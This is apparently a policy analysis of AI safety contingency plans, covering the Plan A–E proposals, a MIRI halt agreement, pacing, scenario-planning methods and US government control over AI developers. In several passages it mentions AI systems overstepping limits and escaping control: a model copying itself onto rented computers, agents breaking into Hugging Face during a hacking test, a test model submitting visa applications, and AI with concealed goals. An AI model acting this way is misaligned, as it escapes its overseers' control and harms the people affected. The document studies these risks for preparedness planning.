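Greenblatt's Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months, then quickly hands the work over to AI. Plan D is for a small team with limited computing power in a company that is mostly unwilling to help. Plan E assumes even less willingness to help.

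This arrangement suits a contingency plan because the right action at a milestone depends on who is prepared to take it. It also shows how little a single company can do. If American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei writes, the leading company's lead will often be near the bottom of Plan C's range.

Anthropic has argued that stronger export controls, together with action against distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs), might secure a 12- to 24-month American lead over China. That would give the US government time for Plan B. But export controls also encourage smuggling. Kokotajlo, interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, warns that smuggling may leave China unable to account for its own chips, and so unable to prove that it is keeping an agreement. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal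 them.

The AI Futures Project uses some of the same letters for different plans. Its Plan D is to race. Its Plan C is to race but use a few months of the lead for safety, and its Plan B adds measures to hold China back, possibly including sabotage. Plan S shuts down frontier development. Plans B, C and D can each serve as a fallback if negotiations with China fail. In the group's short scenarios, the negotiations fail because the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance.

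### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The scenario assumes that America makes good decisions, while other countries act as they realistically would. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, and Kokotajlo describe the main stages:

- **2029:** The United States and China agree to reveal where their AI chips are and stop all new training for about six months. Engineers modify existing data centres so that they can only run finished models.
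- **2030:** Training resumes in new data centres that both countries can monitor.
- **Early 2030s:** Companies in several countries train more capable AI, up to a ceiling that the two governments raise together.
- **Mid-2030s:** Development pauses at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment under guard.
- **About 2040:** Once people are confident that AI is aligned, they give it certain powers, such as control over nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

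Under one proposed agreement, America and China each regulate their own companies. Researchers must publish their algorithms and training methods, but not the model weights. If the agreement collapses, the two countries destroy the data centres built under it. To make this possible without a war, China builds its new centres in Canada and America builds its new ones in Mongolia, where the other country could easily seize them.

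The scenario's conditions are more useful than its dates. Training resumes only when the governments are confident that nobody can steal the weights, and the pause at expert level can last indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The timeline, however, is outdated. In July, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, before the scenario's agreement. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI might surpass top experts before 2028. If these forecasts are right, a president who waited until 2029 would probably be too late.

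Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then ask China to match its rules. A domestic rule can take effect without a treaty, and it would make the American offer more credible. Kokotajlo also expects it to slow Chinese developers, since they copy much of their progress from American ones. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan before publication, had argued that it relied too heavily on the idea of a race with China.

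Kokotajlo suggests limiting developers to using 20% of their computing power for research and training, compared with perhaps half today. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% or 50%. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of further research, estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would slow an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) about sixfold. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, going from 50% to 20% would make progress take about twice as long. This matches Kokotajlo's higher guess of 50%, though both figures come from the same group.

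### Objections to Plan A

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan avoids the hardest negotiation. The plan gives China access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment.

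Kokotajlo replies that China probably obtains the algorithms already, because American companies' security is poor, and that the United States would keep its lead in computing power. The first point weakens as the companies improve their security, which is also part of the plan. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5–20%.

Kokotajlo's best evidence that politics can change quickly is the American government's sudden intervention over Anthropic's models in June. He also cites about 100 war games in which the players quite often agreed to shut AI down, but usually after an AI had escaped. War games are weak evidence of what real presidents would do, but these suggest that governments should draft an agreement before they want one.

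Tom Davidson objects that Plan A would build up what he calls "dry tinder". Under the plan, countries keep building data centres while limiting what researchers may do with them. If the agreement fails, companies can use all that computing power to race. Epoch AI has estimated that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in less than two years. If ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times as fast, one that would have taken a year would take two months.

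If the agreement breaks down, *AI 2040 Plan A* calls for destroying the new data centres, which would return computing power to about its level before the agreement. This works only if both governments carry it out during a crisis. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan, accepts that building more data centres is a good idea only if the destruction is reliable, verification works and faster progress brings large benefits. A version that limited computing power from the start would be safer if the agreement broke down.

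Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open research might produce an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on ordinary hardware, which would make controls on data centres useless. Kokotajlo answered that the plan does slow research on algorithms, and that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter noted that if only the two governments knew such an algorithm, each could run it secretly.

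Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that people and AIs working together on alignment would probably reach wrong answers. He values Plan A mainly because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Plan A concedes part of this and says the most likely failure is that regulators mistakenly approve a dangerous AI, especially in the early years. Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

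### MIRI's agreement to halt development

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. No one could train a model such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but people could keep using existing models.

Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half efficiency would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But the computation needed for a given capability has been falling threefold each year. If that continued for four years, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in less than three weeks. The agreement therefore also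 restricts research on more efficient AI, which the proposal acknowledges is controversial and normally a bad idea.

Governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development.

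Alexander gives three reasons not to wait that long. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse. China or the United States might hide about 1.5% of its chips, which he thinks could produce a dangerous AI after more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, which makes cheating easier. The AI Futures Project sensibly suggests that governments should prefer a halt if they expect the agreement to be stable and think more capable AI would add little to safety research, and Plan A otherwise.

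A more immediate problem in late 2026 is that Scher and colleagues designed the halt to start before AI could substantially automate AI development. If AI can already do this, they write, governments must also control inference (running finished models), which requires more intrusive inspection. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research. A government adopting the agreement now should at least prepare the rules for inference.

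### A plan for Europe

Negele and colleagues, from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, ask the president of the European Commission to order an AGI Preparedness Report. Its leader would need exceptional political authority and technical credibility, and would present the report within months to the heads of government in the European Council. The report would cover how Europe can gain economically without losing its independence, how its societies can prepare for lost jobs and new security threats, and what kind of global governance Europe should seek. It would also specify which actions the EU should take and which its members should take.

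Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75% in the United States, so it can do little to control the pace of frontier AI development directly. Its strongest source of influence is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines.

The proposal has a clear owner and a short deadline but no milestones, because its purpose is to get a plan written. It is modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which took about a year. AI is moving too fast to wait that long, so the Commission should publish the most urgent recommendations first.

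### The argument over pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that AI improving its own successors "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposes three steps: placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

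An open letter from AI company employees asks for less, calling on governments to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter and defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability is developed in a country or worldwide. Someone who opposes a slowdown today could sign the letter so that the tools exist later.

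The strongest practical reason for pacing is that some actions take a long time to complete. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one. Even halving the pace would help. If time horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, the developer that needs 12 months to isolate its computers could wait until the horizon reached 59 hours, instead of 21, before starting.

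Some critics reject the premise of Plan A. The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, and others think it is a long way off. Mowshowitz disagrees with them, but accepts that people who think superintelligence is a long way off should oppose Plan A. Their objection is weaker against a slowdown that starts only when a milestone is reached.

Other opponents think a slowdown is unnecessary or would mean losing the race with China. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had on its own delayed a model over safety concerns.

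A slowdown also delays cures and economic growth. Alexander calls preventing technological progress historically one of the worst possible bets, but replies that Plan A's slow path would still bring enormous growth, with the economy growing by about 85% in a year in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that mainstream economists expect growth to stay near 3%, so this reply will convince only people who already expect AI to transform the economy. For anyone else, the harm from a slowdown depends on how long it lasts, which is another reason to state the conditions for ending it.

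### Actions by cost and reversibility

The plans' authors disagree about the future, but many of their first steps overlap. IFP, a Washington think tank, calls for no-regret actions such as Congress requiring AI companies to report incidents in automated research and protect whistleblowers. It also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* asks companies to share more about their models' capabilities and how they build them. "Low-regret" is more accurate than "no-regret", because detailed disclosures can also help rivals.

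Preparatory actions cost more and are useful only if someone later needs them. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds that research and policy work now could reduce the cost of later agreements and the security concerns they raise. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes equipment that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. Devices would tap the network, and separate computers would repeat some of the work to check that the owner had run what it declared. Kokotajlo estimates that the first verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars, which is cheap compared with having to switch the data centres off.

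Pausing training, capping research computing and limiting data centres to inference are all reversible, and a government can lift a cap in a day. But these measures set developers back, and a company that loses its lead may never recover it. Governments can reduce this harm by applying the same limit to every developer at once.

The irreversible actions include releasing model weights, giving AI control over weapons and training a system that people cannot contain. Plan A's research transparency is also irreversible, even though its authors want progress to be reversible. Governments cannot withdraw an algorithm that everyone has read, although they can destroy a data centre. *Total research transparency would be nice* supports publication because people could learn which practices are dangerous and stop them. Some of Plan A's authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. It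 would be better to try auditing first, because governments can move to publication later but cannot undo it.

### A specimen table

The table below combines actions from the published plans. It is an illustration, and no developer or government has adopted it. The lead times marked "assumed" and the assignment of owners are invented.

| Milestone and indicator | Owner | Action | Lead time | Sources |
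|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. AI development doubles its pace**, by an outside evaluator's central estimate | Developer: chief executive | Give outside evaluators permanent access to internal data | 11 weeks for a first assessment | Amodei; METR for the indicator and lead time |
| | Government: Congress | Fund CAISI with at least $84 million a year | One year (assumed) | IFP |
| | Outside organisation: head of hardware research | Build equipment that limits existing data centres to inference | 1–2 years | 80,000 Hours; Alexander for the lead time |
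| **2. AI speeds up AI software research threefold**, by the same evaluator's estimate | Developer: board | Stop training more capable models and spend the company's lead on safety | One day (assumed) | Clymer for the milestone; Greenblatt |
| | Government: AI regulator | Cap research and training at 20% of computing power | One month with existing powers (assumed) | 80,000 Hours |
| | Outside organisation: evaluator's director | Repeat the assessment and publish the result | 11 weeks | METR |
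| **3. AI can do nearly all AI research without people**, in outside tests on unpublished projects | Developer: head of computing | Switch off training computers and admit inspectors | Days (assumed) | 80,000 Hours |
| | Government: president, with China's leadership | Halt new training while both countries build monitored data centres | 6–18 months for the data centres | 80,000 Hours |
| | Outside organisation: verification team | Repeat samples of declared work to detect hidden training | 1–2 years to develop | *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*; Alexander for the lead time |
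| **4. AI matches top experts in nearly all cognitive work**, in tests graded by experts | Developer: head of safety | Keep the AI in secured data centres and use it for alignment research | 6–12 months to secure them | Alexander; 80,000 Hours for the lead time |
| | Government: both countries' regulators | Forbid more capable AI until alignment methods have a years-long record | None, if the halt at milestone 3 is in force | Scher and colleagues |
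| | Outside organisation: international scientific panel | Report whether researchers agree that the methods work | Several years | Scher and colleagues |

According to METR's central estimate, Anthropic had reached the first milestone by October 2026. If the outside organisation started building the inference equipment in November, it would finish between late 2027 and late 2028. That would be just in time if the third milestone arrived at Kokotajlo's July median, but possibly too late if it arrived as early as his colleagues forecast in November.

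A cruder alternative, which needs no new technology, is for inspectors to visit each data centre and confirm by hand that the chips are cold and switched off. Kokotajlo thinks the two countries could do this today, but it would interrupt every service that runs on those chips. The owners of the third milestone should still plan for it, including which hospitals and other essential users would keep access.

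The president's action at the third milestone also depends on China. If China refuses, the government has to fall back on Greenblatt's Plan B and use whatever lead the United States has. A real plan would set a date for abandoning the negotiations, because the lead shrinks while American developers pause and Chinese ones continue.

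## How to choose the scenarios to prepare for

The specimen table leaves out sudden events, and planners can imagine far more of those than anyone could rehearse. Suppose an unreleased model turns up on rented computers. That event alone could be any of 40 scenarios, because a thief may have taken the model or it may have copied itself, it may have come from any of five companies, an employee may or may not have helped, and the developer may or may not have noticed.

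Each scenario is also unlikely to happen exactly as described. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone steals a frontier model next year. If a planner's scenario specifies one of five companies, one of two suspect states and an accomplice on the staff (say one theft in three), the chance of that exact theft is below 1%. British officials kept an influenza pandemic at the top of their risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that then came was COVID-19, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the preparations had not anticipated its spread by people without symptoms.

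A plan can therefore cover only a small sample of what might happen, and people tend to pick the events that already worry them.

### The American list of 15

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the president's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios. The Department of Homeland Security used them to work out what police, fire and medical services had to be able to do. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the council left out industrial accidents and floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because it thought that responders already had tested ways of handling them or that the 15 scenarios required the same abilities.

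Some state and local officials objected to how many of the scenarios were terrorist attacks and doubted that the scenarios were plausible. The department replied that it had not ranked the scenarios by risk and did not need to, because it wanted them only to identify the capabilities the country needed.

That reply is partly convincing. The department drew up more than 1,600 tasks from the scenarios, picked out about 300 critical ones and grouped them into 36 capabilities. GAO found that 30 of the 36, such as search and rescue, applied to natural and accidental disasters as well as terrorist attacks. The bias towards terrorism remained mainly in prevention, where every capability concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues cite the 12 terrorist scenarios as a warning that a hand-picked list skews the capabilities planners derive from it. The list did skew the department's capabilities, but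 much less than one would expect from the number of terrorist scenarios.

Spending was more lopsided. The department gave state and local governments $11.3 billion in four years, mostly to address terrorism. The scenarios were only part of the cause, because Congress and the president had also ordered a special emphasis on terrorism. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reports that the department did not agree to shift its focus to all hazards until 2005, after first responders complained. Hurricane Katrina struck that August. A major hurricane was on the list of 15, but the department did not expect to finish setting up its programmes for assessing and training responders until October 2008.

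### Filling every box

Mengesha and colleagues sample scenarios instead of picking them. They start with four classes of threat. One of them, power concentration, covers the use of AI to give control to very few people. For each class they choose three axes with two values each, and look for a scenario that fits every combination.

| Class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
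| Loss of control | Few or many hold the AI capability | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or has not begun improving itself recursively |
| Power concentration | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does | The user has or lacks authority | AI acts alone or a person approves each step |
| AI and biology | Intended or not | Authorised or not | Few or many hold the capability |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or not | Few or many hold the capability | AI acts alone or a person approves |

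Three axes with two values each give eight scenarios per class, or 32 across the four classes, although the team says its library has 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another. When several events fit the same combination, the team prefers the more severe ones.

The axes help by making planners consider combinations they would otherwise skip. Most people asked for a loss-of-control scenario will describe a single powerful AI that escapes and does visible damage. Planners using the axes must also describe a scenario in which many organisations use the AI, it has not improved itself and the harm is intangible. For example, AI advisers in dozens of ministries might gradually steer decisions without any failure that an official would report. But the planners still choose the classes and the axes, so a different team would produce a different library. Preferring severe events also biases the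 library towards catastrophe.

### Rating what a government could do

The next step is to list capabilities, each consisting of a function applied to a target. "Contain × deployment", for instance, means cutting off a model that people are already using. Raters then judge each capability in each scenario on five criteria:

| Criterion | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for it? | 0 or 1 |
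| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation? | 0 or 1 |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it, for lack of a realistic substitute? | 0 or 1 |
| Effectiveness (E) | How far would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
| Externalities (X) | What harm would its use do? | 1 (money and effort only) to 3 (severe) |

Raters divide the scenario into a sequence of moments because timing affects their answers. A cut-off, for example, usually works better early, but a government can more easily improvise one later. Raters judge effectiveness at the first moment when the measure is needed, it could reach its target, and a government acting in good faith would agree to use it. The assumption of good faith may not hold for power concentration, since the government may be the one seizing power.

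Finally, the government chooses a decision rule. Let S be a scenario's severity, from 1 for a national crisis through 2 for a global catastrophe to 3 for a threat to humanity's survival. For a capability c, two of the rules count scenarios s as follows:

No-regret(c) = |{s : A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2}|

Insurance(c) = |{s : N = 1, E ≥ 2, S ≥ 2}|

The no-regret rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing severe harm. The insurance rule counts the catastrophes in which it helps and nothing else could replace it. In this invented matrix, an N marks a necessary capability and a dash one that does not apply:

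| Capability | Escaped model (S = 3) | Engineered pathogen (S = 2) | Seizure of power (S = 2) | Hospital cyberattack (S = 1) | No-regret | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene agencies | E2, X1 | E2, X1, N | E1, X1 | E2, X1, N | 3 | 1 |
| Shut off cloud computers | E3, X2, N | – | E2, X3, N | E2, X3 | 1 | 2 |
| Produce vaccines | – | E3, X1, N | – | – | 1 | 1 |

Convening the agencies is the best no-regret choice because it helps in three of the four scenarios. Shutting off cloud computers scores highest on insurance, but only because the insurance formula ignores side effects. One of its two points comes from the seizure-of-power scenario, where a shutdown would do severe harm and the people seizing power might want the ability to order one. Adding the condition X ≤ 2 to the formula would reduce the shutdown's count to 1. A government should probably add this condition, or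 at least review every case with severe side effects separately.

### Results of the 2026 pilot

In the pilot, which covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, coordination ranked highest under most rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries led nearly every ranking. The exception was a rule that counts only decisive capabilities (E = 3, X ≤ 2), under which mobilising institutions qualified in one of the library's 28 scenarios (4%) and cutting off a deployed model qualified in nine (32%).

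Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings stay this stable, a government could act before deciding which risks it cares about most. But some of the stability comes from the method, because every rule except the decisive one accepts a capability that is only partly effective. The case for coordination rests more on the fact that naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking that it has working contacts at AI companies, requires so few resources that even weak evidence justifies it.

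Loss-of-control scenarios looked hardest to handle. Some needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all 12 would work is only 28%. A government that built half of them might have almost no effective response. But no state has dealt with such an event, so the raters were making informed guesses about which capabilities are indispensable. Biological scenarios needed few indispensable capabilities, and existing institutions could supply more of the response.

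Containment of computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure was the only family of capabilities needed solely for threats to humanity's survival. The other nine also helped in lesser global catastrophes. If that holds up, preparing for the worst cases adds a few tasks to the work rather than requiring a separate programme.

The full matrix would have at least 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairs to rate. The team tried using language models as extra raters, but says researchers must first validate them against experts. The method would show a government which capabilities to hold, but it doesn't include triggers for starting to build them. The government would have to work out each start date by counting back using the capability's lead time. The method also doesn't measure what any particular country can already do.

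### Scenario sets made for other purposes

Other groups have published AI scenarios that planners could borrow. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible worlds. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office in March 2025. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, presents eight geopolitical outcomes.

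| Set | Purpose | Selection | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | List what governments must be able to do | Combinations of three axes in each class | About 30 emergencies |
| Government Office for Science | Test policies in any department | Research and expert judgement on six uncertainties | Five worlds in 2030 |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Draw security officials' attention to neglected risks | Mostly extreme cases from 30 combinations | Five worlds in 2030, with policy responses |
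| Pavel and colleagues | Explore how AGI could shift power between states | Degree of centralisation and who gains | Eight outcomes, including a halt to AGI development |

The British scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and adoption is limited, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts and has concealed goals. For the first edition, in 2023, the office started with 32 combinations of five uncertainties and removed those that made no sense. Experts then voted for the final five from the remaining 13. The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. The scenarios assume no action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see how well it works.

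Nobody can rehearse a response to a whole world like Slow Burn, but planners can check whether their response to an emergency would still work in it. Mengesha and colleagues found that every emergency in their library could occur in at least two of the five worlds. However, even the fastest world, Take-Off, may already be too slow. In it, AI surpasses experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, whereas Lifland and colleagues think that could happen before 2028.

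Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five rates of progress, two degrees of controllability and three numbers of leading developers into 30 possible scenarios, and choose five. Two of the five involve superintelligence that people can control. They think such control is highly unlikely, but include it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. That is a good reason, since a plan should cover what powerful people are trying to bring about.

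Their other choices have held up less well. They wrote no separate scenario for uncontrollable AI below the level of AGI because they assumed it would be easier to control, although they mention the danger in a scenario called "Precarious Precipice". The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to the scenario they left out than to the rogue superintelligence they included, and it is the best argument so far for writing a scenario for every combination of capability and controllability.

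RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes outcomes such as "Cold War 2" and "The Corked Bottle". These can help a foreign ministry decide what it wants from AGI negotiations, but they are too broad to help an official work out whom to call on the first day of a crisis.

### Likelihood or variety

There is a strong practical case for ranking scenarios by likelihood. In a 2009 monograph for the US Air Force, RAND recommended that leaders make open, subjective judgements of probability and harm to filter what it called the "parade of terribles". Money is limited, and leaving scenarios unweighted does not avoid the judgement, because the ranking then depends on how many scenarios are listed for each threat. If the invented matrix above had three more pathogen scenarios with the same ratings, vaccines would rise to 4 on both counts and overtake shutting off cloud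 computers, even though nobody had decided that pathogens mattered more. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Under deep uncertainty, though, one low estimate can remove a scenario from the list. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments would need plans even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were only 5%. That is about 1% a year, or 1,000 times the minimum for including a risk in Britain's security assessment.

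Planners often don't need to know how likely each scenario is. In the matrix, convening agencies passes the no-regret test in every scenario where either of the other capabilities does, so it has the widest coverage regardless of the probabilities. Officials need a probability only to choose between vaccines and the cloud shutdown, and even then they need only a rough idea of whether a pathogen or an escaped model is the greater danger. It therefore makes sense to choose a varied list of scenarios and consider their likelihood when dividing the budget.

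### A named response or a general capability

A team that rehearsed one scenario a quarter would need eight years to rehearse 32. For most scenarios, it will have to rely on general capabilities, which is reasonable when the first day's work would be much the same whatever had happened. Whether a thief took a model or the model copied itself, somebody has to find the copies and get cloud companies to shut down the machines running them. *Building a Contingency Menu* advises American military and counter-terrorism planners to take a similar approach, with a menu that doesn't rely exclusively on either threats or scenarios.

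A scenario should have its own named response when the general one would fail or make matters worse. An escaped model qualifies if the pilot is even roughly right, because a dozen capabilities would have to work together within hours and people would need to know the order in which to use them. An engineered pathogen may need only an extra page in the existing public-health plan, explaining how to get records of the attacker's conversations from the AI company. One of the library's scenarios, "Winning the AGI Race", had no indispensable capability, so it probably belongs in a strategy rather than among the emergencies.

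Working through one scenario in detail also exposes assumptions that a matrix hides. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give participants an acute crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. A named response should therefore have one version for when a government has days to act and another for when it has months.

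The Institute for Defense Analyses says a defence planning scenario should be relevant, reasonable, free from bias, reusable and helpful to decision-makers. The "reasonable" criterion needs care with AI, because few officials in 2024 would have accepted a scenario in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into a real company. In Britain, a Ministry of Defence committee reviews the department's scenarios twice a year. The American list of 15 scenarios was not regularly reviewed in this way, and Mengesha and colleagues observe that it kept shaping the country's capabilities long after the threats had changed.

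A government takeover of a developer needs its own prepared response because most general plans have the developer call the government for help, and in this case the government would be giving the orders.

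## How a government could take control of AGI development

"Nationalisation" is too broad a term for planning. A government could ask to test a model before release, tell its contractors to stop doing business with the developer, order the developer to cut off foreign users, or buy the whole company. Each would call for a different response. The table lists seven forms of control in the United States, roughly from weakest to strongest.

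| Form | Legal basis | Main limit | Latest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review before release | None needed | The developer can decline | Executive order of 2 June 2026 |
| Procurement pressure | Freedom to choose suppliers; supply-chain laws | Courts can overturn punishment for speech | Pentagon against Anthropic, 2026 |
| Export-control order | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Covers only access by foreigners | Directive of 12 June 2026 |
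| Compelled contract | Defense Production Act, Title I | Cannot force anyone to work for the company | Threat against Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Equity stake | Agreement with the company | Needs money from Congress and a willing seller | Intel, 2025 |
| Direction of training | No clear law yet | Needs new legislation | Bills in Congress, December 2026 |
| Ownership or a centralised project | An act of Congress | Compensation at market value | None in AI |

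A government can go from voluntary measures to binding ones without taking the steps in between. In June 2026, the Trump administration issued a binding order to Anthropic ten days after the president signed a purely voluntary scheme.

### Voluntary review, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The voluntary scheme comes from the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that the scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing.

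Trump had rejected a stronger draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says that even the weaker version sets up significant institutions, including the classified tests and a government-managed review period. If Congress later made the review compulsory, most of the institutions and procedures it needed would already exist. Semafor reported that officials had finished the detailed framework by 1 August, but that the White House would not say whether it would publish it. A developer left out of the briefings might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

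In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with Trump that commits them to police themselves. Trump calls it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Days later, he created the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

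The Force seems unlikely to recommend a takeover. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, has rejected a pause and thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He may let the industry set its own safety standards through a self-regulatory organisation, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026).

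Even so, the Force has been firm with the companies. In its first case, an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, and the Force's leaders responded that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". They had made no new rule requiring notification, so the warning depended on the government's other powers over the companies.

On 3 December, officials met the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and set the deadlines for outside auditors and board committees. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports two other commitments. By 31 December, each company will announce how it will monitor its models to stop them getting into computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January, each will have minimum standards for its internal controls.

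These are still promises, but a company that broke one would now miss a public date agreed with the White House. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, writing that a bill requiring government approval before every release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

### Procurement pressure and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can usually stop buying from a company whenever it likes. It can do much more damage by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, because government contractors may then have to stop using the company's product too. The laws that allow this concern suppliers that an adversary could use for spying or sabotage.

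In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it drop the restrictions. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied publicly on 26 February that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

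The Pentagon carried out only the first threat. Trump ordered federal agencies to sever ties with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits.

In late March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation, calling it "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", as Semafor reported. But in April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under a different law, while accepting that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). As a result, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, Anthropic lost its access to Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

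At a hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 27 August, the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, Fortune (2026) reported. The government was expected to appeal, and the Washington case was still open.

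The dispute therefore faded without a clear legal resolution. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who oversees the Pentagon's technology, said Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk despite a ruling against the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Michael is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and is building the system through which AI companies, including Anthropic, will report incidents.

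The lawsuits protected most of Anthropic's business, but the first relief took about a month and the main ruling took about six months. A smaller developer that relied on military customers might not have survived that long. A developer should therefore know what share of its revenue it would lose if the government and all its contractors stopped buying.

### Compelled contracts

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make a company accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence and perform it before any other work. In 2020, Trump used the act to make General Motors produce ventilators. Deliberately disobeying such an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

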